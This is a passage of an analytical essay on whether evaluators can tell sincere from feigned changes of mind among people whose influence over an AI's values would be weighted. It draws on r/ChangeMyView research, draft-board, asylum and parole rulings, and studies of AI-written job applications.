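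Strategic participants might not need to pretend. The statements in the task are about facts, such as how the economy performs under different presidents. A person could honestly revise their beliefs about all of them and still refuse to reconsider how much freedom is worth compared with safety. They would earn a high score for a real ability and use the extra weight to promote values that no argument would change. An evaluator could reduce this problem by using moral arguments instead of factual evidence, but would then have to decide which moral arguments are strong.

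### Conversation

A discussion between participants gives an evaluator more evidence than a slider rating does. In *Conversational receptiveness* (2020), Yeomans, Minson and colleagues studied the language that makes people seem willing to engage with opposing views. They collected written replies to views that the writers disagreed with, and had other people rate how receptive each reply seemed. They then used an algorithm to learn which features of the wording were associated with high ratings. Replies seemed more receptive when writers acknowledged the other person's point and hedged their own claims, and less receptive when they flatly contradicted the other person.

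The researchers then had government executives discuss contentious policies in pairs. Executives whom the algorithm or their partners rated as more receptive also came across as better teammates and advisers. The executives' ratings of their own receptiveness did not predict this. People seem to be poor judges of how open they sound, which is another reason to distrust questionnaires.

But sounding open is easy to learn. The team turned the algorithm's findings into a short "recipe" for receptive writing, and people who followed it seemed more persuasive and more desirable to work with, without having to become more willing to change their minds. A strategic participant could use the same recipe, and an evaluator who scored the wording would be rewarding the style. Later work by some of the same researchers found that people also pick up the style from their partners, so a participant's score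 would depend partly on their partner.

Another reason for caution about the 2020 paper is that Harvard found that one of its co-authors, Francesca Gino, had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. This does not show that the data on receptiveness are flawed, but it makes independent replication more important.

In experiments on live conversation, Collins and colleagues found that speakers struggled to tell whether their partners were paying attention. A distracted person can look attentive by nodding, smiling and saying "right" at suitable moments. A strategic participant could do the same during an opponent's argument without taking in any of it.

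Collins argues that some things listeners say are much harder to fake. To ask a good follow-up question or refer back to a detail from ten minutes earlier, a person has to have heard what the speaker said. An evaluator could use such remarks to identify participants who hadn't listened at all. These remarks are much weaker evidence of openness, because someone who is looking for weaknesses in an argument will listen carefully too.

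## What a debate forum shows about declared changes of mind

On r/ChangeMyView, a debate forum on Reddit, people announce changes of mind every day, outside any psychology study. A user posts a view and the reasoning behind it, and others try to argue them out of it. If a comment changes the view, even partly, the poster replies with the Greek letter delta (Δ) and explains how and why.

*Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) describes a poster who thought people should be free to drive at any speed as long as they weren't reckless. One reply asked who would decide what was reckless, and how courts would assign blame after a crash. Another pointed out that drivers rely on others going at a similar speed, and that someone doing 65 mph barely has time to react to a car doing 40. Of the two, only the second earned a delta.

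*ChangeMyView Through Concessions* (2018) quotes the forum's rules for posts. Posters must "personally hold the view and be open to it changing", explain it in at least 500 characters, and be available to start replying within three hours. Moderators can check the length and the reply time, but not whether someone is open. Every poster has to accept the openness rule, so accepting it doesn't distinguish open posters from the rest. In the busier discussions that Tan and colleagues studied, about 70% of posters never gave a delta, the forum's marker for a reply that changed the poster's view. Some may have been stubborn, and others may have heard nothing that should have changed their mind.

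### Who gains from a delta

Most posters have little to gain by faking a change of mind, because the delta goes to the commenter who persuaded them and the poster gets no points. A program adds the delta to the commenter's total, which appears beside their username and on a leaderboard. One of the forum's moderators called the prize "some internet points" in a letter printed by the economics blog EconLog (2015). A few posters may still give a delta to end an argument politely, and a commenter who badly wanted points could open a second account to award themselves deltas.

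Reasons-weighted aggregation reverses this, because the person who concedes gains influence. The forum therefore shows roughly what declared changes of mind look like when people aren't rewarded for making them. Most people's records of giving deltas are too short to show how open-minded they were before a weighting scheme began. In the data used in *On the Relation between Opinion Change and Information Consumption on Reddit* (Petruzzellis, Bonchi and colleagues, 2023), 84.1% of users who had given a delta had given only one. Deltas given after the scheme began would be much weaker evidence, because pretenders could lie about their starting views.

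Deltas also depend on things other than the poster's openness. Tan and colleagues found that posters were more likely to give one when more people challenged them, so someone whose post attracts a crowd will tend to seem more open than an equally open person who gets a handful of replies. In discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two to arrive were about three times as likely to succeed as the tenth. Commenters who wrote five replies in an exchange with the poster won a delta only about once in 3,000 attempts, and none of the 129 who wrote six or more did. An evaluator who watched only long arguments would therefore see hardly anyone concede, whether or not the posters were sincere.

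### Whether openness shows in advance

An evaluator may be unable to recognise open-minded people by how they state their views. In a pilot study by Tan and colleagues, people compared two posts and tried to pick the one whose author could be persuaded. They were right 50% of the time, no better than chance.

Tan and colleagues then trained statistical models on 10,743 posts and tested them on 1,529 others. They used only posts that at least ten people had challenged and whose author had replied at least once, so that a view wouldn't be counted as resistant to change just because nobody had tried to change it. They also left out posts containing the word "changed", in case their authors had edited them to report the outcome.

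Several of the models beat chance, but only slightly. The paper reports a score of 0.54, where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Given one post that led to a delta and one that didn't, the model would rate the right one as more changeable 54% of the time. Suppose a model could distinguish sincere from strategic participants equally well, and that its ratings follow a bell curve. In the earlier example of 60 sincere and 40 strategic participants, tripling the weight of the top-rated half would raise the sincere share of influence from 60% to about 61%.

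The features that did help were mostly matters of style:

| More common in changeable views | More common in resistant views |
|---|---|
| "I" and "me" | "we" and "us" |
| Calm and happy words | Excited words |
| Comparatives, such as "better" | Superlatives, such as "best" |
| "help", "please" | "anyone", "certain", "ever", "nothing", "wrong" |
| More paragraphs, bold text and bullet lists | Fewer of these |

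People who wrote changeable posts also used more words that suggest control or success, which Tan and colleagues read as a sign of self-confidence. Someone who feigned open-mindedness by sounding meek might therefore sound less like them. Hedging wasn't among the features that helped identify changeable posts, even though it makes people sound receptive.

Anyone who has seen the list can follow it, though. "Nothing ever justifies a speed limit, and anyone who disagrees is wrong" could become "I think drivers choose better speeds than governments do. Please help me see what I'm missing." The view is the same, and the rewrite takes a few seconds. Posters on the forum had no reason to do this, so their wording may have been a real but weak clue to how open they were. That would probably change as soon as people could gain influence by sounding open-minded.

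The readers and the models were predicting who would give a delta, not who was insincere. An open-minded poster who heard only bad arguments therefore counted as resistant. The outcome also depended partly on the comments, which the opening post can't reveal. These results give an evaluator reason to distrust first statements, but the evaluator might still learn more from how someone responds to particular arguments.

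An AI evaluator that tried to do this might also struggle. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used 3,016 pairs of replies from the forum. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. Eight AI models played the part of the poster, read each reply separately, and judged whether it had changed the poster's view. Their judgments matched the real poster's between 54% and 59% of the time, with GPT-5.5 doing best, when guessing would have given 50%.

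The models also erred in opposite directions. Half of the replies had succeeded, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite predicted success for about 80% of all replies and GLM-4.7 for about 33%. If an evaluator used one of these models to predict how a sincere person would react, ordinary people would seem stubborn compared with Gemini's predictions and easily swayed compared with GLM's.

Taken together, the eight models judged a change of mind more likely when the post used words like "I" and "my". Chen and colleagues found no such pattern in the real deltas, but their design could hardly have shown one, because each post supplied as many failures as successes. Tan and colleagues' results suggest that this wording is a clue to a change of mind. Someone feigning open-mindedness could exploit it just by writing in the first person.

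### What earns a delta

A delta shows that a comment changed someone's mind, but not that it should have. When Tan and colleagues compared similar replies to the same post, they could pick the one that earned a delta about 60% of the time just by choosing the longer one. Longer replies have room for better arguments, so this doesn't prove that posters are shallow.

The commenter's manner seems to matter as well. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, analysed 3,051 posts from Tan and colleagues' collection and the comments on them. They had a language model label which of ten strategies each reply used, and then estimated how each strategy related to winning a delta. A positive coefficient means that a delta was more likely:

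| Strategy | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Conceding and compromising | +0.86 |
| Building empathy and rapport | +0.39 |
| Using logical reasoning and evidence | −0.16 |
| Challenging assumptions and arguments | −0.37 |
| Deflecting and diverting attention | −0.48 |

At face value, posters give way to people who are nice to them and are slightly less likely to give way when given evidence. More charitably, Freeborn and colleagues suggest that concessions and empathy help an argument get a fair hearing. Commenters may also be friendlier to posters who are already giving way. The labels are also rough, since the model may have counted replies that only mentioned evidence as logical reasoning.

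Deltas were hard to predict even partway through a discussion. Freeborn and colleagues showed unfinished discussions to two versions of the language model Llama and asked how likely the poster was to change their mind. Even after the researchers adjusted the forecasts using some of the data, the forecasts were slightly less accurate than a reference forecast based on the average success rate.

If concessions help commenters win deltas, the forum rewards one display of openness. A commenter who wants deltas then has a reason to concede something whether or not they mean it. We can't tell from the deltas which concessions were sincere, because a poster may respond just as warmly to a fake one.

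*Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) links persuasion on the forum to similarity in the values people express there. In its data, 91.3% of users had received no deltas. If posters are more easily persuaded by people who share their values, someone with unusual values will meet fewer commenters who can persuade them. They would give fewer deltas and look less open than other people, even if they were just as responsive to reasons.

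Counting deltas also doesn't show how much people changed their minds. Freeborn and colleagues distinguish between abandoning a view, qualifying it, and admitting that the other side has a good point, but users could award the same delta for any of the three.

### What people do afterwards

Someone who has really changed their mind might start to behave differently, and an evaluator could look for this instead of relying on the announcement. Petruzzellis and colleagues compared 13,871 people who had given a delta with 15,026 who had posted on the forum without giving one. They looked only at posts on social and political subjects, and tracked where the posters commented among 51 social and political communities on Reddit. A person counted as having left a community if they commented there in the year before their post but not in the year after, and as having joined it if they commented there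 only in the year after.

Overall, people who had given a delta were no more likely to join or leave these communities than people who hadn't. Seven communities were exceptions, including r/PoliticalHumor and r/LateStageCapitalism. Most of them were for satire and memes, and people who had given a delta were generally more likely both to join and to leave them. The clearest one-way movement was out of r/The_Donald, a community of Donald Trump's supporters, which people who had given a delta were roughly 20% more likely to leave. Petruzzellis and colleagues think that Reddit's restrictions on that community, and its eventual ban, might explain this. But the ban applied to both groups, so it would explain the difference only if it affected one group more, for example because the two groups had posted at different times.

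The overall result is weak partly because most changes of mind are small. The poster who accepted speed limits had no particular reason to stop commenting on r/Libertarian. People also comment in communities they disagree with, sometimes to argue. The measure is also crude, since it counts someone who comments once in a year as taking part but not someone who reads every day without commenting. Some people in the comparison group may have changed their minds without giving a delta, which would make the groups look more alike than they were.

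The subject of a post did help predict where the poster went next. Among people who had given a delta, a model given only the post predicted which communities they would join or leave almost as well as one that used their past activity. But this may just reflect their interests, since someone who posts about gun laws is likely to join communities about guns whether or not they have changed their mind.

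Petruzzellis and colleagues found a larger difference when they compared people who posted on r/ChangeMyView with similar users of r/AskReddit, a general question-and-answer community. The r/ChangeMyView posters had 1.51 times the odds of joining or leaving communities. If 40% of the r/AskReddit users had done so, for example, about 50% of the r/ChangeMyView posters would have.

Something other than open-mindedness may explain why people who post on r/ChangeMyView join and leave more communities. They may post there because they have recently become interested in politics, which could also lead them to new communities. The researchers matched them with r/AskReddit users on how much they commented, how active they were in the 51 communities and how long they had used Reddit. Before matching, however, people from r/ChangeMyView had commented in 107 communities on average, compared with 46 for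 r/AskReddit users. Matching on the amount of activity may not have removed all of that difference, and people who comment in so many communities will probably join and leave more of them whatever they think.

An evaluator who withheld extra weight until people's behaviour changed would therefore turn away many sincere participants. Pretenders could easily pass this test, since joining a community takes one comment. It would be fairer to look for behaviour closely tied to the view, such as whether the poster now keeps to the speed limit, but an evaluator could rarely observe it.

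### How moderators handle bad faith

The forum's rules forbid users from accusing anyone there of arguing in bad faith or being unwilling to change their view. Users who suspect this should ask clarifying questions and, if they are still suspicious, message the moderators. An evaluator would probably need a similar rule. Influence over an AI's values is relative, so people could increase their own share by getting rivals marked down for feigning open-mindedness.

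*Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView* (Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 798 users and found that this was the least popular of the five rules for comments. Its average rating was 3.5 out of 5, while the other four scored above 4. The survey shows how much people disagree about whether a comment is rude or off-topic, which is easier to judge than whether a poster is open to changing their view. It didn't cover the rule requiring that openness, so it can't show how well moderators enforce it.

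Users judged comments that had been reported for breaking a rule. Their judgments correlated only loosely with the moderators' decisions, from 0.15 to 0.45 depending on the rule. Two users judging the same comment disagreed 30% of the time. Four moderators also reviewed 134 comments, disagreeing with one another about 14% of the time and with the forum's original decisions 26% of the time. That sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included comments with different histories of reports and removals. Still, moderators judging whether a person is open to reasons would have less to go on than the text of one comment, and would probably disagree more.

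Panels could make such judgments more consistent, but they take a lot of time. Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) built *Venire*, an AI system that predicts which cases moderators will disagree about and recommends sending those to a panel. In a simulation based on crowdworkers applying one of the forum's rules, the system had to send 60% of cases to a panel to come close to the consistency of sending them all.

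Moderators are more relaxed about deltas. The rules ban joke and sarcastic ones, and ask for an explanation "so we know it's genuine". But moderators tend to warn people who break this rule before removing anything, and one told Koshy and colleagues that they "prefer to let users award deltas for whatever reason they choose". Koshy and colleagues think this makes sense because deltas bring no privileges. If awarding a delta gave someone influence over a widely used AI, moderators would have to investigate explanations they can now take on trust.

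## How tribunals judge whether a change of heart is sincere

Posters on r/ChangeMyView gain little by faking a change of mind, but doing so elsewhere may keep someone out of a war, let them stay in a safe country or get them out of prison. Draft boards, asylum officials and parole boards have been trying to spot pretenders for decades.

### Conscientious objection

During the Korean War, US law exempted men from fighting if their religious beliefs made them oppose all war. As the Supreme Court explained in *Witmer v. United States* (1955), a man seeking this exemption filled in a questionnaire about his beliefs and cited evidence of them, such as earlier public statements. His local draft board could also interview him. If the board refused and he appealed, the FBI investigated, a hearing officer met him, the Department of Justice recommended an outcome, and an appeal board decided.

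Philip Witmer, a Jehovah's Witness who worked in a hat factory, asked for a draft exemption as a farmer in January 1951. He promised to grow more each year and help "the war effort", but apart from a few acres that fed the family, nobody had worked the farm for 23 years. In the same papers he claimed to be a conscientious objector and wrote that the exemption for ministers did not apply to him. The board refused the farming and conscientious objector claims. Eight days later he asked for an exemption as a minister, and within another week he had left the factory. He later objected even to non-combatant service, comparing it to making snowballs for another boy to throw.

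The FBI's report included statements that Witmer seemed "very religious and very sincere", and the hearing officer who interviewed him recommended the exemption. The Department of Justice disagreed because of his inconsistent statements and his offer to help the war effort. The appeal board denied the exemption, and a court convicted him after he refused to join the army.

The Supreme Court upheld the conviction, with two justices dissenting. It called sincerity "purely a subjective question", on which objective facts matter only as clues. Nobody had reported that Witmer seemed shifty, so the justices looked at his record. His conflicting claims counted most. "Even firemen become dubious after two false alarms", wrote Justice Clark. The justices also noted that Witmer had given no evidence that he had expressed his objection to war before. They could overturn the appeal board's decision only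 if it had "no basis in fact", so they did not decide for themselves whether he was lying.

A lawyer could have helped Witmer a lot by telling him to make one claim and leave out the war effort. His mistakes might show deceit, but he might also have been a sincere man who wanted to stay home and tried every box on the form. A test of consistency is hardest on people who prepare badly, whether or not they are sincere.

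Officials can sometimes notice when a claimant changes his story. In *Blalock v. United States* (1957), the court held that a draft board could consider that a man had changed his attitude to defence work after learning that his first answer hurt his claim. This check works only if the claimant gives a first answer before getting advice.

Timing can also count against an applicant. In *United States v. Corliss*, the court upheld the conviction of a man who hadn't claimed to be a conscientious objector on his first questionnaire. The US Court of Appeals for the First Circuit (1975) reviewed a case in which officials had judged an applicant insincere mainly because of when he applied, and remarked that measuring sincerity is "often an elusive business at best". A late claim is suspicious but may still be sincere, because many people first think hard about killing when they are about to be forced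 to do it. Likewise, many participants might first think hard about an AI's values when the evaluator invites them to take part.

Because the US forces now rely on volunteers, an objector usually has to explain a change of mind after joining. The US Coast Guard's *COMDTINST 1900.8* (1990) told officials to consider an applicant's upbringing, conduct and religious activities, how they formed their convictions, and whether they and their supporters were credible. An Air Force rule reproduced by the GI Rights Hotline requires "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than proving a claim more likely true than not.

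Applicants can get plenty of help with their applications. The Black Vault's *Conscientious Objection Background* is a web page of past applications that removes the names but keeps the reasoning. In 2017 the Department of Defense removed from its general instruction the questions that directly asked applicants for evidence. Bill Galvin, writing for people who counsel objectors, warns that this change could lead applicants to fail unless they get good advice. Sincere applicants may well need such help, but it would be just as useful to someone pretending to object.

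### Religious conversion and asylum

Some asylum seekers convert to Christianity after leaving a country where converts face persecution. If officials believe the conversion is sincere, they may get protection they would otherwise be refused.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Bundesamt für Fremdenwesen und Asyl contre JF* (2024) concerned an Iranian man in Austria. He first applied for asylum in 2015, saying that the Iranian secret service had questioned him and that he had faced prosecution as a student for criticising a preacher. Officials didn't believe him. In 2019 he applied again as a Christian, and they accepted that he had converted out of "inner conviction" and practised his faith. They still refused him refugee status, because Austrian law required his new faith to continue a conviction he had already shown in Iran.

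The judges ruled that EU law does not allow this requirement. Officials have to examine each case individually and can't presume that a person who converts after leaving home is abusing the system. A genuine conversion rules out abuse. If an applicant faked the conversion, the state may refuse refugee status but may not send them back to a place where their life or freedom would be in danger.

An earlier record is one of the hardest things to fake, so Austria understandably wanted one. But someone who has only just changed their mind won't have one. An evaluator who demanded early signs of a participant's new view would reject people whom a good argument had recently persuaded.

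In *M.A.M. v. Switzerland* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of a Pakistani man who had tried several churches in Switzerland before settling on the Salvation Army. He attended regularly, and dozens of its members came to his baptism. A pastor accompanied him to his asylum interview and wrote a letter confirming that he took part in church activities. The Swiss courts had to establish that the conversion was genuine and "sufficiently strong, serious, consistent and significant", and found it credible. The European Court agreed, but held that the Swiss authorities had not looked closely enough at the danger he faced in Pakistan. Among other things, they should have asked how he intended to practise his faith there and whether his family knew.

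Asylum interviewers often test what applicants know about their new religion. The Church Times (2019) reports that British officials asked Reza, an Iranian convert, to name the twelve disciples and the mountain where Jesus gave the Sermon on the Mount, which the Gospels don't name. *Assessing credibility in conversion-based asylum claims* describes another applicant, rejected by Britain, who gave the wrong colour for the Bible's cover and couldn't list the Ten Commandments. The article points out that people can learn such answers without being sincere. It also cites a study of 619 Afghan converts in Sweden, which found serious shortcomings in how officials handled their claims because the officials relied so much on knowledge.

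Researchers and campaigners would prefer questions to be more open. *A review of psycho-legal issues in credibility assessments of asylum claims*, which covers 21 articles, recommends open questions over tests of knowledge and religious practice. A report by the charity Open Doors, summarised in Article 18's *Converts' asylum claims should hinge on personal experience of faith*, suggests asking when and where the person first experienced Christianity and what steps led them to accept it. Inventing such a story takes more work than memorising a list of disciples, and officials can check some of its details. But a pretender who has attended church for a year will have real details to use.

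Officials also have to decide what a real conversion looks like. Schouwstra, in a master's thesis on Dutch asylum decisions, finds "a vast space for subjectivity" and a Western Protestant bias in the main concepts. *What Is Truth?* finds that power dynamics in German courtrooms influence how judges assess converts' credibility. Berlit, Doerig and Storey (2015) compared practice across Europe using judgments and official questionnaires collected by 40 judges from 13 countries. This research suggests that the same convert would do better with some officials than with others, although it doesn't measure how often that happens. In Witmer's case, the hearing officer and the Department of Justice reached opposite conclusions from the same file.

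An evaluator could easily have a similar bias. Someone who lists the three arguments that changed their mind will probably seem more responsive to reasons than someone whose views changed after years of caring for a sick parent.

Turning down the benefit is perhaps the most convincing evidence of sincerity. In an earlier Strasbourg case, an Iranian in Sweden at first refused to rely on his conversion because he didn't want to use his faith to get asylum. A participant who declined extra weight would seem sincere for the same reason. But the evaluator couldn't reward this with extra weight, because pretenders would then decline it too.

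### Remorse and parole

Remorse differs from conversion in that prisoners usually have to show it to the people who decide whether to release them. They also have to admit the crime. *The Innocent Prisoner's Dilemma* (Medwed, 2008) examines how parole boards' reliance on admissions affects innocent prisoners. They can feign remorse, which improves their chance of parole but may make it harder to clear their name, or they can maintain their innocence and perhaps stay in prison.

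The Neal Davis Law Firm describes the case of Clark and Hardin, who spent more than twenty years in prison for murder. DNA evidence and the discovery of a detective's dishonesty helped free them. While seeking parole, Clark had admitted the murder and expressed remorse, and prosecutors later gave this as one reason for trying both men again. If Clark was innocent, his remorse for the murder can't have been real.

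According to The Tyee's *The Innocence Trap* (2013), Canadian parole boards repeatedly refused to release innocent prisoners, partly because the prisoners maintained their innocence. MOJO Scotland, a charity for victims of miscarriages of justice, reports that prisoners there once couldn't get parole without taking courses that required them to admit guilt. These accounts come from journalists and campaigners and concern people the system failed, so they can't show how much remorse improves an ordinary prisoner's chances of release.

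An innocent prisoner who admits guilt can lose the hope of exoneration. A guilty prisoner who feels no remorse has less to lose by admitting it. Requiring admissions therefore deters some innocent prisoners, while guilty ones who can fake remorse pass. A participant who rightly refuses to concede to bad arguments is in a position like the innocent prisoner's.

Medwed proposes, among other reforms, limiting the use of parole hearing transcripts in later court proceedings. Innocent prisoners would then lose less by admitting guilt, but the board would learn even less from an admission about whether a prisoner was sorry.

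Parole boards also watch how prisoners behave, and some evidence suggests that false remorse looks different from real remorse. Leanne ten Brinke and colleagues filmed 31 Canadian undergraduates describing real wrongs they had committed, with either genuine or fabricated remorse. The researchers coded the emotions in nearly 300,000 frames, according to UBC Okanagan. Students who were faking switched directly between positive and negative emotions more often, showed fewer neutral expressions in between and hesitated more when they spoke (Medical Xpress, 2011).

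These are differences between groups, so they don't show how often a parole board would be right about a particular prisoner. The students also had much less at stake than a prisoner does. Ten Brinke's dissertation, *Darwin the detective* (2012), likewise criticizes most laboratory studies of deception for involving trivial lies and people with little reason to tell them. A sincere prisoner might also hesitate out of fear, and an insincere one could rehearse.

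Even a real difference in behaviour might not help an evaluator much. In the earlier example of 60 sincere and 40 strategic participants, suppose that 40% of the sincere and 60% of the strategic hesitate noticeably when they describe a change of mind. If everyone who doesn't hesitate gets triple weight, the sincere participants' share of influence rises from 60% to about 65%. If coaching then makes the strategic participants as fluent as the sincere ones, their share falls back to 60%.

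### What a prepared pretender could supply

With time and advice, a pretender could produce most of the evidence that these tribunals use. Some sincere people can't.

| Evidence | How a pretender could supply it | Sincere people who may lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Views expressed before the benefit was available | Only by planning far ahead | Anyone who changed their mind recently |
| Regular activity, such as churchgoing | By attending for a year or two | People who worship alone or work at weekends |
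| A consistent account | By rehearsing with an adviser | People who are confused, frightened or badly translated |
| Supportive witnesses | By convincing a pastor or friend first | Newcomers and isolated people |
| Knowledge of a religion | By studying | People who read little |
| Visible remorse | By practising | Innocent prisoners and people who hide their feelings |

Sacrifices are harder to interpret. Witmer gave up a job he had held for three years, but the draft board noticed that he did so about two weeks after it refused to exempt him. A sacrifice is more convincing if the person makes it before knowing what it could earn them.

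Witnesses are most useful when they have known the person for a long time and don't expect to be questioned. A pastor who meets an asylum seeker after a first application has failed may be as easy to fool as the official deciding the case, and may also want to help. Longtime friends are harder to fool but may share the pretender's aims.

Pretenders might still find all this too much trouble, since two years of Sunday services is a lot of time to spend on something they don't believe in, though asylum may be worth it to them.

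### Why nobody knows the error rates

These tribunals have judged many people, but officials rarely learn afterwards who was sincere, and approval rates don't show who was. According to GAO's *Conscientious Objectors* (1993), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the armed forces processed up to 200 applications a year in 1988–1990 and approved about 80 to 85%. During the Gulf War in 1991, the number of applications rose to 447 and the approval rate fell to about 61%. GAO (2007) later counted 425 applications in 2002–2006, of which 53% succeeded.

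The fall in 1991 is what one would expect if war attracted more pretenders and officials recognised them. But officials may simply have become stricter because the forces needed people. If *s* is the share of applicants who are sincere, *h* the share of sincere applicants whom officials approve, and *m* the share of pretenders whom they approve, the approval rate is

$$A = sh + (1-s)m$$

Only *A* is known, and very different values of the others give the same result. All four of these imaginary situations produce the Gulf War's 61%:

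| Applicants who are sincere | Sincere applicants approved | Pretenders approved | Successful applicants who are sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 80% | 70% | 25% | 92% |
| 40% | 85% | 45% | 56% |
| 40% | 61% | 61% | 40% |

The officials are always right in the top row and no better than chance in the bottom row. Having a second official judge the same cases would show how often the two agree, but they could agree because the same performance fooled them both.

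DNA evidence sometimes shows that a prisoner who claimed to be innocent was telling the truth, but not which guilty prisoners faked their remorse. Officials could check whether converts still go to church ten years later, but some sincere people lose their faith, and some pretenders may come to believe.

An evaluator could learn a little more by secretly hiring people to feign open-mindedness. The share of them who earned extra weight would give an estimate of *m*, at least for hired actors. Estimating *h* would still require a group of people known to be sincere.

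### Convictions and responsiveness to reasons

A tribunal asks whether someone really holds a particular belief. The evaluator faces a similar question when a participant claims to have moved from 90 to 70 on freedom over safety. The evaluator could, for example, check whether the participant now argues for 70 among friends, just as an asylum official checks whether a convert goes to church. This might expose someone who only pretended to concede, but it would miss anyone who lied about starting at 90.

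Sincerity also doesn't show that good reasons led to the new view. A man who became a Christian because of a dream may be entirely sincere, and asylum officials don't have to decide whether a dream is a good reason. The Coast Guard told its officials to take particular care not to reject genuine beliefs just because they conflicted with the officials' own. An evaluator of responsiveness to reasons, however, has to judge the reasons themselves.

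Responsiveness also produces less evidence. A pacifist or a Christian has chances to act on their belief every week, but a responsive person may behave just like a stubborn one until they hear a good argument against something they believe.

An evaluator would be glad to hear an AI say that a good enough argument might change its mind, but in one respect tribunals look for nearly the opposite trait. The US Navy's rule on discharging objectors, *Convenience of the Government*, requires an objection to war that is "firm, fixed, and sincere", so a sailor who said the same thing could weaken their case.

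An evaluator also has less reason than an asylum tribunal to give people the benefit of the doubt, because the consequences of mistakes differ. Rejecting a genuine convert may lead to their death, while believing a false one doesn't usually take protection away from anybody else. A sincere participant whom the evaluator misjudges loses only some influence, but a successful pretender gains influence at everyone else's expense.

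## What happens to a signal when AI makes it cheap

Asylum seekers and conscientious objectors could always get help with a written statement, but good help took time or money. AI can now write one in seconds. The best field evidence on how this affects a signal comes from job applications, where employers used to treat a carefully written cover letter as a sign of a good worker.

### Tailored proposals on Freelancer.com

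*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin says employers there get around 60 applications within a few minutes, so any information beyond the price is valuable to them. The paper's data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in April 2023 the site added a tool that writes a proposal in one click.

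The researchers measured how well a proposal fitted the job by having a language model score it 0, 1 or 2 on each of nine questions. Five were about tailoring, such as whether the worker had clearly read the details of the post, and four were about general quality, such as grammar and relevant experience. The tailoring questions counted double, but a proposal almost identical to another by the same worker got no points for tailoring. The researchers then rescaled the total to run from 0 to 18.

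Before ChatGPT, workers spent about a minute and a half on average reading the post and writing the proposal. The same worker tended to score higher when they took longer. These are the main changes that Galdin and Silbert observed:

| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Value to employers of a score one standard deviation higher | $25.67 | $14.85 |
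| Increase in a hired worker's chance of finishing with a five-star rating, per point of score | 1.7 percentage points | about zero |

The dollar figures come from employers' hiring choices. Before ChatGPT, an applicant whose score was one standard deviation higher was as likely to be hired as one who asked for $25.67 less, on jobs that paid between $30 and $250. The later figure understates the decline because scores had become more spread out, so one standard deviation covered more points. One point was worth about $9 before ChatGPT and about $3 afterwards.

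Workers who spent longer on their proposals were still more likely to do the job well, but employers can't see how long someone spent. Proposals from the site's own tool scored 11.9 on average, and among these, the ones that took longer scored lower.

AI may not explain the whole decline. The average job attracted 29 applications in the earlier period and 63 in the later one, so employers may also have read each proposal less carefully. But the timing points to AI, since the value of a high score began to fall after ChatGPT came out and fell further after the site introduced its tool.

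In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) looked more closely at the months around the tool's launch, using 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs on the same site. They measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job post. Only certain paid plans included the tool, so they compared workers who had access with workers who didn't. Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations, and workers who had previously written generic letters gained the most from having access.

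Tailoring then became a weaker predictor of callbacks, meaning private chats that employers start with applicants. The link weakened by 52% overall, by 70% for letters from the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Some of those written without it may have come from ChatGPT, but workers who wrote their own probably got less credit for tailoring too. An evaluator who became suspicious of AI-written accounts might likewise give less credit to a sincere participant who had spent an evening writing their own.

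Within the first month, employers who had hired on the site before the launch cut the weight they gave to tailoring by about half, and employers who were new to hiring there cut it by more than a quarter. The new employers had no earlier hires there to compare with, and may simply have known that AI could write such letters. This is mildly encouraging for an evaluator, who never finds out how responsive participants really were but can know which displays of responsiveness AI makes easy.

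### Who loses when the letter stops working

Galdin and Silbert could not observe workers' ability directly, so they inferred it from workers' prices and effort, using a model of the market before ChatGPT in which more capable workers find it easier to put effort into a proposal. They then simulated the same market without informative proposals.

In the simulation, employers hire the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Without proposals to judge by, employers rely more on price, and abler workers tend to charge more. Able workers who need high pay to make a job worthwhile lose the most, with a 24% drop in their chance of being hired. Average wages fall by 5%. Employers end up about as well off as before, because the lower wages make up for the weaker workers.

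Cui and colleagues saw no change in the share of real jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a finished project. This is compatible with the simulation, where the share of jobs filled also hardly changes, so a large shift in who gets the work might not show up in the totals. But the simulation probably overstates what has happened so far, since employers on the real site still put some value on a tailored proposal.

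The damage also depends on what people use instead. Cui and colleagues found that workers' reputation scores, which are based on past work and reviews, became 22% more strongly linked to their chance of a callback. This helps established workers and makes it harder for newcomers to get started. Reputation may also be a poor substitute, because Galdin and Silbert estimate that the characteristics employers could see, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

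An evaluator who stopped trusting written accounts might turn to people's past records, which would favour columnists and politicians over people who have never published an opinion.

### When AI makes judging easier

AI doesn't always make a signal less informative. In the model of Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the quality of a person's pitch is

$$s = a + e + Gb + \varepsilon$$

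where *a* is effort, *e* is expertise, *b* is how much AI improves that person's pitch, *G* is 1 if AI is available and 0 if it isn't, and ε is chance. The evaluator wants to know *e* but sees only *s*.

Suppose an expert's pitch would score 8 without AI and a novice's would score 5. If AI adds 1 point for the expert and 3 for the novice, the scores become 9 and 8, and the two are hard to tell apart. If it adds 3 for the expert and 1 for the novice, the scores become 11 and 6, and the two are easier to tell apart than before. Even if AI helps both groups equally on average, the evaluator loses information when it helps some individuals much more than others, because these differences are unrelated to expertise.

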